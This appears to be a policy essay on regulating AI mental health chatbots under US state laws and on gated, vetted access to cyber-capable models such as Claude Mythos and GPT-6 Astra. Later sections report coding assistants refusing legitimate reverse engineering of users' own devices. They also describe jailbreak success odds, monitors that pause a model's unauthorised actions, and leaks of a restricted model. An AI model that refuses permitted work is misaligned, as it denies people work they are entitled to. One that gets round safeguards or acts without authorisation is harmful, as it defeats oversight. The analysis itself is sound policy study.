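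Privacy complicates the case for human review, because some people choose a chatbot so that no person will judge them. IT-Online's *Fear of judgement pushes AI use for mental health* (2026) reports a survey by Cognitive FX, a clinic, in which 35% of chatbot users named fear of judgement as a reason for avoiding doctors, slightly more than named cost. The clinic sells treatment, and its figures may not hold more widely. *Why some people are turning to artificial intelligence for mental health needs* (Gelman, 2025) reports that users in a George Mason University poll also worried about the confidentiality of what they typed. A human reviewer makes a service safer in one way but takes away part of what drew these users to it. Review won't protect those who leave for an app that nobody monitors or for a model on their own computer.

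Scult and colleagues think that few clients would switch, because they value a supervised coach that knows their situation. That may be true of people already paying a therapist, but it is less likely to be true of a teenager who has told nobody they are struggling.

### What no study has tested

None of these studies compared the same AI with and without human review.

| Tool | Human check | Compared with |
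|---|---|---|
| Koko | A volunteer approves each draft | Messages that volunteers wrote alone |
| Therabot | Researchers read every message | A waiting list |
| Swedish feedback | A psychologist approves each draft | Human feedback, no feedback, a waiting list |
| Kai | A specialist responds to crisis alerts | Group therapy, a waiting list |
| Grow Therapy's coach | The client's therapist responds to alerts; clinicians read a selection | No group without the coach |

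Review may therefore help patients a great deal, or it may only reassure the people who run the service. The missing trial would be simple to run for mild conditions. Researchers could repeat the Swedish course, send half the patients the AI's drafts directly and the other half the drafts after a psychologist had read them, and compare symptoms at the end.

Researchers would learn little about rare disasters from such a trial. If one patient in 1,000 was seriously harmed and review halved that rate, they would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A more practical test would be to put dangerous replies into the records of invented patients and count how many the reviewers caught, and how quickly. Researchers could also run this test on the Grow Therapy system to see whether software that picks out conversations for a clinician finds more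 of the planted replies than a clinician who reads every conversation.

The trials of Therabot, Kai and the Swedish course screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, and nobody has tested either kind of review on them. It is also unknown whether they would write as openly if they knew someone might read their messages.

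## State laws on AI therapy

Since 2025, legislators in several US states have passed laws on AI therapy without waiting for such trials. Most of these laws are based on the idea that a licensed person should conduct the therapy or at least approve what the AI recommends. They limit what companies may build on general-purpose models, and some also limit what therapists may do with them.

### What four states require

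The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy by AI over the internet. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and for drafting treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions or detect emotions. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

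Nevada's law applies more directly to AI companies. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits a company from claiming that its system can provide professional mental health care, or calling it a therapist or counsellor. A company also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Therapists in Nevada may use AI only for administrative tasks, and they must check any session notes that it summarises. They therefore can't have AI draft a treatment plan for their approval.

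Colorado puts its heaviest duties on therapists. *House Bill 26-1195* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), in force since 12 August, bars a therapist from letting an AI system exchange therapeutic messages with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time. Reading the exchange afterwards is not enough. The therapist must also review and approve any treatment plan the AI writes.

Colorado restricts only the claims that companies selling chatbots make. They may not suggest in their advertising, screens or outputs that the AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist, or that conversations are as confidential as therapy. From January 2027, a separate Colorado law will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy, according to the National Law Review.

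Utah allows mental health chatbots on certain conditions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before the first use, after a week without use, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements. The company may share health information with a contractor the chatbot needs to work, if both follow federal health-privacy rules. That exception seems to cover an app that sends its users' messages to a model developer's API. Fines go up to $2,500 per violation.

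Utah doesn't require a clinician to read a mental health chatbot's messages. Sheppard's *Utah Enacts AI Amendments Targeted at Mental Health Chatbots and Generative AI* describes a legal defence for companies that keep a safety policy and file it with the state. This defence encourages precautions without excluding companies that lack a clinician.

### Why counts of bans differ

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) leaves out Nevada and calls Illinois the first state with a ban, although Nevada's law took effect a month earlier.

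The comparison in the National Law Review suggests that five states bar companies from supplying AI therapy to the public. Nevada forbids the product itself. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont reach much the same result by allowing only qualified professionals to provide psychotherapy. Tennessee only forbids companies from presenting an AI as a therapist, and Colorado's rule for companies is similar.

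The five states differ in what they allow. Maine lets clinicians use an AI's recommendations and treatment plans after approving them, while Rhode Island, with limited exceptions, forbids therapists to use AI to determine treatment plans. Vermont exempts research that a review board has approved, according to Digital Health Insights.

The introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) would have made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The final act omits that clause. Yet Digital Health Insights quotes one of the sponsors, Gretchen Rydin, describing the act as if a licensed human still had to administer all psychotherapy. Anyone who relied on her description would mistake the act for a ban on AI therapy.

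### One message in three products

Suppose someone writes, "I can't sleep, and my family would be better off without me," to three products that use the same model, and each gives the same reply. The first is an app called Your AI Therapist. The second is a wellness app that offers journaling and coaching and states clearly that it is no substitute for clinical care. The third is a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, whose developer does not claim to provide therapy.

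| State | Therapy app | Wellness app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Prohibited unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Probably exempt as self-help | Probably outside the act |
| Colorado | Allowed, but the company must drop the name and any claim to provide therapy | Exempt if it doesn't diagnose or treat disorders | Outside the act unless its screens or replies present it as a therapist |
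| Utah | Allowed with disclosure and limits on data use | Covered if a reasonable person would expect it to help with a mental health condition | Probably not covered, though a lawyer could argue otherwise |

The Illinois entries are the least certain. A reply that calms someone down arguably improves their mental health, and a chatbot that answers personal questions isn't obviously self-help material. If a court read the definition of therapy broadly, the act could cover both the wellness app and the assistant.

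On the likelier reading, the legal result depends mainly on how a company describes its product. This is reasonable because people who choose something called a therapist may expect training, confidentiality and somebody who answers for mistakes, and a false label can stop them from looking for these elsewhere. A rule against such labels puts little burden on honest companies. But renaming the app doesn't improve its reply to the message, and nobody checks the reply in the wellness app or the assistant either.

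Users of a prohibited app can easily move to a general assistant. Whether the move makes them safer depends on how good the app was. Suppose a careful app receives 1,000 dangerous messages a month and mishandles 2% of them, or 20. Suppose also that a general assistant mishandles 9%, the failure rate on suicide in OpenAI's own 2025 tests. If the state closes the app and every user moves to the assistant, there will be 90 bad replies a month. Closing the app reduces bad replies only if fewer than 22% of the messages move to the assistant.

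A poor app gives the opposite result. If it mishandles half the messages, as the publicly available therapy bots did in the tests by Moore and colleagues, closing it cuts bad replies from 500 to 90 even if every user moves. These sums leave out what happens to people who don't move. Some may find a therapist or talk to a friend, but others may get no reply from anyone.

A ban could therefore help or harm users depending on which apps it shuts down, and none of the four statutes requires testing an app's replies. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. That criticism is fair if a ban makes no exception for tools that have done well in trials, although few have.

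### Rules that burden supervised tools

Some of these rules restrict a chatbot more if a therapist oversees it. Under Colorado's act, for example, a therapist wouldn't count as taking part in real time just because Grow Therapy's coach sends alerts or clinicians read its conversations later. The company's therapists could still use the coach if it falls under the act's exemption for coaching, therapeutic homework and similar tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders. It may well qualify, since it is already instructed not to diagnose.

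In Illinois, a licensed professional may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if the therapist reviews and approves the results, according to the National Law Review. Software that scans messages for suicidal intent arguably detects mental states. The prohibition applies to licensed professionals, so the developer of a general assistant can run such software, but a therapist may be afraid to. If the state's regulator reads the clause this way, the act will discourage therapists from using one of the more practical ways to bring a human into a conversation in time to help.

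The act also has no exemption for research. Therabot talked to participants directly, so a similar trial in Illinois might break the law. A later bill before the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption, on the ground that research with safeguards needn't weaken consumer protection. Colorado's exemption covers studies overseen by a registered review board, as long as nobody offers the tool to consumers.

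Written feedback like that in the Swedish trial would face fewer obstacles. A psychologist checked each draft, which is close to the review and approval that Illinois and Colorado accept for treatment plans. Nevada would probably prohibit such feedback, because commenting on a patient's homework is more than administrative work.

### California's SB 903

California nearly adopted a stricter version of Colorado's approach. State senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 903 in January 2026. It passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0 at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

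The bill would have prohibited companies from advertising or offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. It also restricted AI in clinics. As the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) summarised it in August, a licensed professional would have had to review and approve any use of AI to

- make therapeutic decisions
- hold psychotherapeutic conversations with clients
- detect mental or emotional states
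- recommend treatment or make a diagnosis
- screen patients or decide how urgently they need care.

The bill would have required a client's consent to record a session or a screening interview. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that it also divided responsibility between clinicians and their employers. That was sensible, because an employer who sets a clinician's workload largely determines how carefully she can review anything.

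The bill's supporters included associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health agencies, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. In *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, they argue that a chatbot can miss emotional cues, make a psychotic episode worse, or agree with a client who needs to be challenged. Ben Eichert, the union's policy director, said the bill established the "meaningful human oversight" that every high-stakes use of AI requires.

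Their case is particularly strong for triage, where software determines how soon a patient sees a clinician. If it wrongly marks a suicidal patient as low risk, the patient may wait weeks before seeing anyone who could notice the mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reports that the union had recently complained to regulators that Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care provider, was using an algorithm for triage.

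Supporters also wanted to protect therapists from losing work to AI. Illinois had stated the same aim for its own act, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Wanting to keep their jobs gives therapists a reason to prefer rules that require more of their time than patients need, though it doesn't make an argument about safety wrong.

Opponents objected mainly to the clinical rules. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Los Angeles Times that every county in California was short of behavioural health workers. He said the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients get care faster. Padilla's own office reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

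Suppose a clinic receives 200 screening questionnaires a week and software sorts them by urgency. At three minutes each, a clinician would need ten hours to approve all the results, enough time for about ten therapy sessions. If the software recommends a longer wait or no treatment in 40 cases, she could check all of those and a random tenth of the other 160 in less than three hours. However, she might miss an urgent patient among the 144 whose results she didn't check.

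Newsom's reasons resemble Boykin's. In his veto message, quoted in the National Law Review, he objected that the bill would "limit a clinician's use of tools", partly by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He found the bill too broad but invited a narrower version. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he praised the bill's goals. Padilla has promised to reintroduce it in the session that begins on 7 December.

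The objection to approving every routine result is reasonable because reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes. But the veto also blocked the restriction on companion chatbots, which would have required no clinician time. California still regulates chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals, as it has since January 2026, and Newsom signed AB 1979, which will bar health facilities, with limited exceptions, from letting AI independently perform a licensed professional's work.

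Utah is testing a way to reduce human sign-off gradually. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne medicine. Doctors review every prescription at first and at least 10% by the last phase. The company can move to the next phase only if the AI agrees with the doctors 95% of the time and never misses a condition that should stop a prescription. A similar scheme for mental health screening would need stricter limits, because a tool that agrees with doctors in 95 of 100 cases could still miss a suicidal patient in the other five. The advantage of such a scheme over SB 903 is that it allows less review for tools that perform well.

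### Licensing boards, OpenAI and the FDA

A state does not need an AI therapy law to act against a chatbot that claims to be a doctor. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, over a chatbot named Emilie. According to the complaint, Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist who had trained at Imperial College London, gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number and offered to carry out psychiatric assessments. The law firm Holland & Knight calls this the first action by a state medical board alleging that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation.

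The company replies that its characters are fictional and that its site carries disclaimers. A disclaimer is a weak defence when a character gives a false licence number, which a frightened user might take as proof. The Los Angeles Times describes a harder case, a character called "Psychologist" with a note in small type that everything it writes is fiction. Nevada's statute covers that name fairly clearly, since it forbids calling any avatar a provider of mental health care. In other states, a board might have to show that the name itself misleads people.

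OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to use its models for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. An app that meets all of Utah's conditions could therefore still lose access to OpenAI's models. Like the state laws, this rule links access to human review, but OpenAI can enforce it by closing an account without a hearing. People can also disagree about what involvement is appropriate. A clinician might approve every reply, respond to alerts, or read a sample each week, and these arrangements differ greatly in cost. A builder who finds the rule too strict can switch to an open-weight model.

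The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches AI therapy through medical device law. According to Holland & Knight, whether that law applies to a chatbot depends on the chatbot's intended use and functions. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression may therefore need FDA authorisation even if the maker of a wellness app does not. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when it consulted its outside advisers on the subject in November 2025.

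The federal government has also begun a pilot called TEMPO. The National Law Review describes it as involving an AI device for certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. The FDA announced the participants in July 2026.

Device regulation has an advantage over a ban because the maker can present evidence that its product works. But it may favour large companies, which can more easily pay for trials, and it gives others a reason to call their products wellness tools. State law may still limit how a product is used after the FDA authorises it. Colorado exempts tools that the FDA has authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions, but only if they don't "diagnose or treat mental health disorders". A chatbot authorised to treat depression would apparently not qualify, so a therapist in Colorado could not use it with clients between sessions.

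### Rules for children

Children's use of chatbots has led to lawsuits and a separate set of rules. In January 2026, families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas settled five suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. Holland & Knight reports that the families had accused the companies they sued of failing to check ages, alert parents or refer children in danger to someone who could help.

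California and New York have since regulated how companion chatbots treat minors. California's SB 1119 requires companies to assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Companies must also undergo an independent audit. New York's law, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 28 October and in force from January, bans a dozen "unsafe" features, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). For example, a chatbot may not tell a child that it has emotions, flatter the child or encourage secrecy.

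Both laws mostly require companies to change their chatbots rather than exclude children, so a teenager with nobody else to talk to can still use one. But companies will need to know which users are children, and may ask adults to prove their age too. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, warns that some of New York's terms are so broad that a chatbot's ordinary friendliness might break the rules. A cautious company could respond by barring minors altogether.

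In October, eight states also sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The therapy statutes mostly don't cover general assistants like ChatGPT, but the states could sue without deciding whether it was providing therapy.

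## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra for vetted users only

The therapy laws restrict what companies may build on a model but leave the model itself on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers.

Claude Mythos Preview can do many kinds of tasks, but it was best at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and it also worked out how an attacker could exploit many of them.

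Criminals who learn of such a flaw before engineers fix it can use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, and it wanted engineers to start fixing flaws first. It set up Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It said it would not sell such models widely until it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

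### What the AI Security Institute found

Independent tests were valuable here because a company that calls its own model too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used for GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

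With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated networks had no security monitoring and nobody defending them, so the results don't show that the model could break into a bank with a good security team. They are still worrying for organisations without such a team.

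### One model with two sets of safeguards

Press reports sometimes use "Claude Mythos" for two different models, Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. AISI's results are for Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June together with Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the public, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A US government order soon interrupted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

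The Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their work in risky areas, and vetted users of the Mythos models face fewer of these safeguards. By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The gap comes from tasks where the safeguards intervened, so the public loses little in that kind of work by using Fable.

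The loss is greater in security work. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that in fewer than 5% of sessions, Fable 5 routed requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying AI models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Because attackers are rare, most of those sessions were probably harmless.

A week before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It wanted safeguards that were precise as well as strong. Sending questions on whole subjects to a weaker model is less precise than Anthropic wanted, but it let ordinary customers use Fable 5 for everything else, two months after Anthropic had withheld its predecessor from them completely.

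### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic vets security workers through a scheme that at first offered one level of access to its less capable models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos to the scheme and split access into three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
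| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work and confirms that their accounts are well protected. For the Red Team tier, a company also needs background checks on its staff and evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a past test report.

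Approved users give up some privacy in return for fewer blocks. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and people review the flags. Customers who were already exempt from data retention can stay exempt, so Anthropic has to rely more on knowing who they are. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

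Building on the model requires another approval. Suppose two certified testers in Nairobi founded a firm in March 2026, and a clinic asks them to test its network. They can probably get Defense Access within days. For Red Team Access, a small firm must normally have been in business for a year, unless it has other proof, such as public credit for finding a flaw. Once approved, the firm must apply again to serve clients. The clinic may then receive only finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, and may never prompt the model.

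Each service or product needs its own approval, much as in OpenAI's old review of GPT-3 applications. The review rule is useful because a model's mistaken report could lead a clinic's only technician to look for a flaw that doesn't exist. But the firm could not sell a security assistant that answers the clinic's questions directly, because Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt.

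### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

On 1 September, five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest danger level. A model gets this rating if, without human help, it can either turn unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems into working attacks, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Experts who tested Astra found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

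OpenAI did not withhold the whole model. It planned to let ordinary customers use Astra with strong safeguards, and reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers. Approved defenders would follow through Daybreak, OpenAI's vetting programme, which has two tiers:

- Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, for work such as investigating a break-in.
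- Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security research and authorised attacks.

OpenAI checks applicants' identity, makes them confirm that their work is lawful, and monitors their use. It says individuals must be adults, and it also considers how much an applicant could contribute to cybersecurity in general. Since September, individuals have needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password.

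The two tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an August test of how often the company's models would carry out requests for advanced attack work. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue users. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% for Red users. Blue approval made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them after OpenAI had removed the outer filters. The test doesn't show how much Blue approval helps with everyday defence.

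### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By June the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic then admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

The restriction allowed time for repairs before attackers had a similar tool, though the partners could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. To repair 10,000 flaws in that time, engineers would have to fix about 830 to 1,670 a month, while the model kept finding more.

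OpenAI has published figures on repairs for a different programme, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits that looks for flaws in open-source software and helps to fix them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted, or about one accepted patch for every four issues. Some issues may have been harmless or duplicates, and work on others was probably unfinished, but the figures suggest that a count of flaws found greatly overstates the protection gained.

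Restricting Mythos to vetted users did not keep everyone else out, either. According to a copy of an article from The Verge, at least a few unauthorised parties got access to it within about a month of its announcement.

Such leaks become more likely as the list grows. Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by early September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. If each had the same one-in-a-thousand yearly risk as the researchers in the earlier gated-download example, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 86%. Unlike with a download, though, the developer can close the account once it notices.

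### Defenders without access

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders met high refusal rates from the leading models. Getting approval can solve this quickly. One researcher wrote for AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked his work in the morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon. But in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports getting Daybreak Blue, using it for one day and losing it without explanation. Nobody has verified the complaint, but an engineer who loses a tool during a break-in can't wait days for support to reply.

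Large firms had an advantage from the start. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A small competitor had to work with weaker models while these two used Mythos Preview. Axios calls the developers a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but the company reserves its strongest cyber models for applicants it has approved.

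Both companies have tried to reduce the disadvantage for smaller defenders. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Anthropic let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). These customers get much of the defensive benefit without being able to ask the model for an attack. The schemes also bring in business. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason both to admit paying customers and to be careful.

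Foreign users' access depends partly on the US government. Anthropic's June expansion reached NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But a Brazilian company that wants top-tier access to test its power grid must pass a review in which the US government takes part. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers whether a country's laws could force an applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. OpenAI's approved users include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies, so a contractor that Anthropic rejects might be able to go to OpenAI.

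By December, access to Mythos was much wider than in April. An independent researcher with a paid Claude plan and a passport could apply for it and expect an answer in about two days, though the highest-risk work remained closed to individuals. Anthropic's price had also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens.

### Blocked work on people's own devices

In November 2026 people complained that coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI were blocking reverse engineering, which means taking software apart to learn how it works. Some wanted to repair or change devices they owned, such as televisions that show advertisements. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that Claude Code users got warnings and refusals when they tried to decompile programs (turn them back into readable code). One person claimed that OpenAI had banned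 his account after he used its coding tool, Codex, to study Samsung televisions. There is no evidence that removing advertisements triggered the blocks.

Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied that nobody should lose an account merely for reverse-engineering a device. He said the blocks were largely accidental and that OpenAI was fixing them. His explanation is plausible, because someone looking for hidden commands in their own television sends much the same requests as someone planning to attack other people's. OpenAI had warned in September that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't seem related to security.

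Vetting does little for these users. A professional tester can apply for Daybreak or for Anthropic's scheme, but somebody who wants to fix one television has no security job to put on an application. A developer could ask such users to confirm that they own the device, or restrict them only when they try to reach other people's machines. People could lie about ownership, so the second measure would probably work better.

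After running into similar blocks, security consultant Matt Brown used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his own propane tank. He said overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to buy hardware and use other models. Gomes predicted that restrictions would push users to where developers could not see them, though one consultant is not much evidence of a trend. A malicious user could make the same switch, but would get a weaker model.

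### Oversight or prevention of misuse?

Vetting served mainly to prevent misuse. A developer that keeps a model on its servers can log requests and close accounts without knowing its customers' names, as the GPT-3 case showed. Vetting gives it more control when it switches off the filters for people who need to do dangerous work. If an approved tester starts to attack a hospital, Anthropic knows whom to report and can cut off the tester's whole firm. Without vetting, it would have to keep strict filters on everyone, including the hospital's defenders, or remove them for criminals too. The vetting schemes therefore widen access beyond what the public gets.

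Restricting access does less to control a model that acts on its own. OpenAI separates misuse by people from actions that a model takes without authorisation, and checking a user's identity prevents only the first. Giving approved users models with weaker safeguards may make the second more likely. OpenAI relies on training and monitoring to deal with unauthorised actions. When its monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before Astra continues. This human review of outputs works for ordinary customers as well as approved ones.

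Restricting access had a mixed effect on outside scrutiny. AISI could test Mythos Preview while it was still closed to the public, and Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But a university researcher without access could read the account but couldn't repeat the tests.

Withholding all of Mythos Preview is harder to judge than vetting people for its riskiest uses. The best argument for withholding it is that filters fail. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and other filters or a closed account may stop the attacker first. Still, an attacker who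 gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the same underlying model that vetted users have, whereas in April the public had no version of Mythos to trick.

This makes a two-month delay reasonable for a model that could take over an undefended network, especially since the partners were using the time to find and fix flaws. The case for delay weakened once Anthropic could separate the dangerous abilities from the rest, because a longer delay would also have kept the model from people who wanted it for chemistry homework or accounting software.

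Letting the companies alone choose the defenders is harder to justify. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic again makes the decision. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large security projects. That body could also set the entry rules and hear appeals, while the developers kept their logs and their power to cut off an attacker.

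## The US government's order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
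| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 26 June | Some US organisations get Mythos 5 back; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a few partners |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### A voluntary review

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design the review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also instructed the Department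 of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft of the plan in late May, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Under one clause of the order, the review scheme gives no authority for compulsory licensing. The clause doesn't stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and the Commerce Department required one ten days later.

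### How a rule about nationality closed the model to everyone

Export control law lets the US government require a licence before a company supplies sensitive goods or technology to foreigners. Officials had mostly used it on things like advanced chips. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the directive was the first use of this law to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. US law can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country, which may be why the directive covered foreigners in the country, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

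The department can require a licence for a particular product by sending one company an "is informed" letter, without first writing a general rule. Digital Applied (2026), a guide for software businesses, describes the directive as a restriction of this kind.

According to Mondaq, Anthropic received the directive at 5:21pm on a Friday and had 90 minutes to comply. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script to see when Fable would stop answering him, and it stopped at 9:59pm. If the 90-minute figure is right, that was about three hours after the deadline.

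Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not block only foreign nationals because it had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. A US internet address, for example, doesn't show that the user is a US citizen.

Nationality also doesn't predict well who will misuse a model. If 80% of Fable's users and 80% of its misusers were foreign, barring foreigners would stop 80% of the misusers but also 80% of the harmless users, which is no better than barring 80% of users at random. The rule might work better against spies from hostile states, but it also covered Britons and Canadians, and a spy could borrow an American's account.

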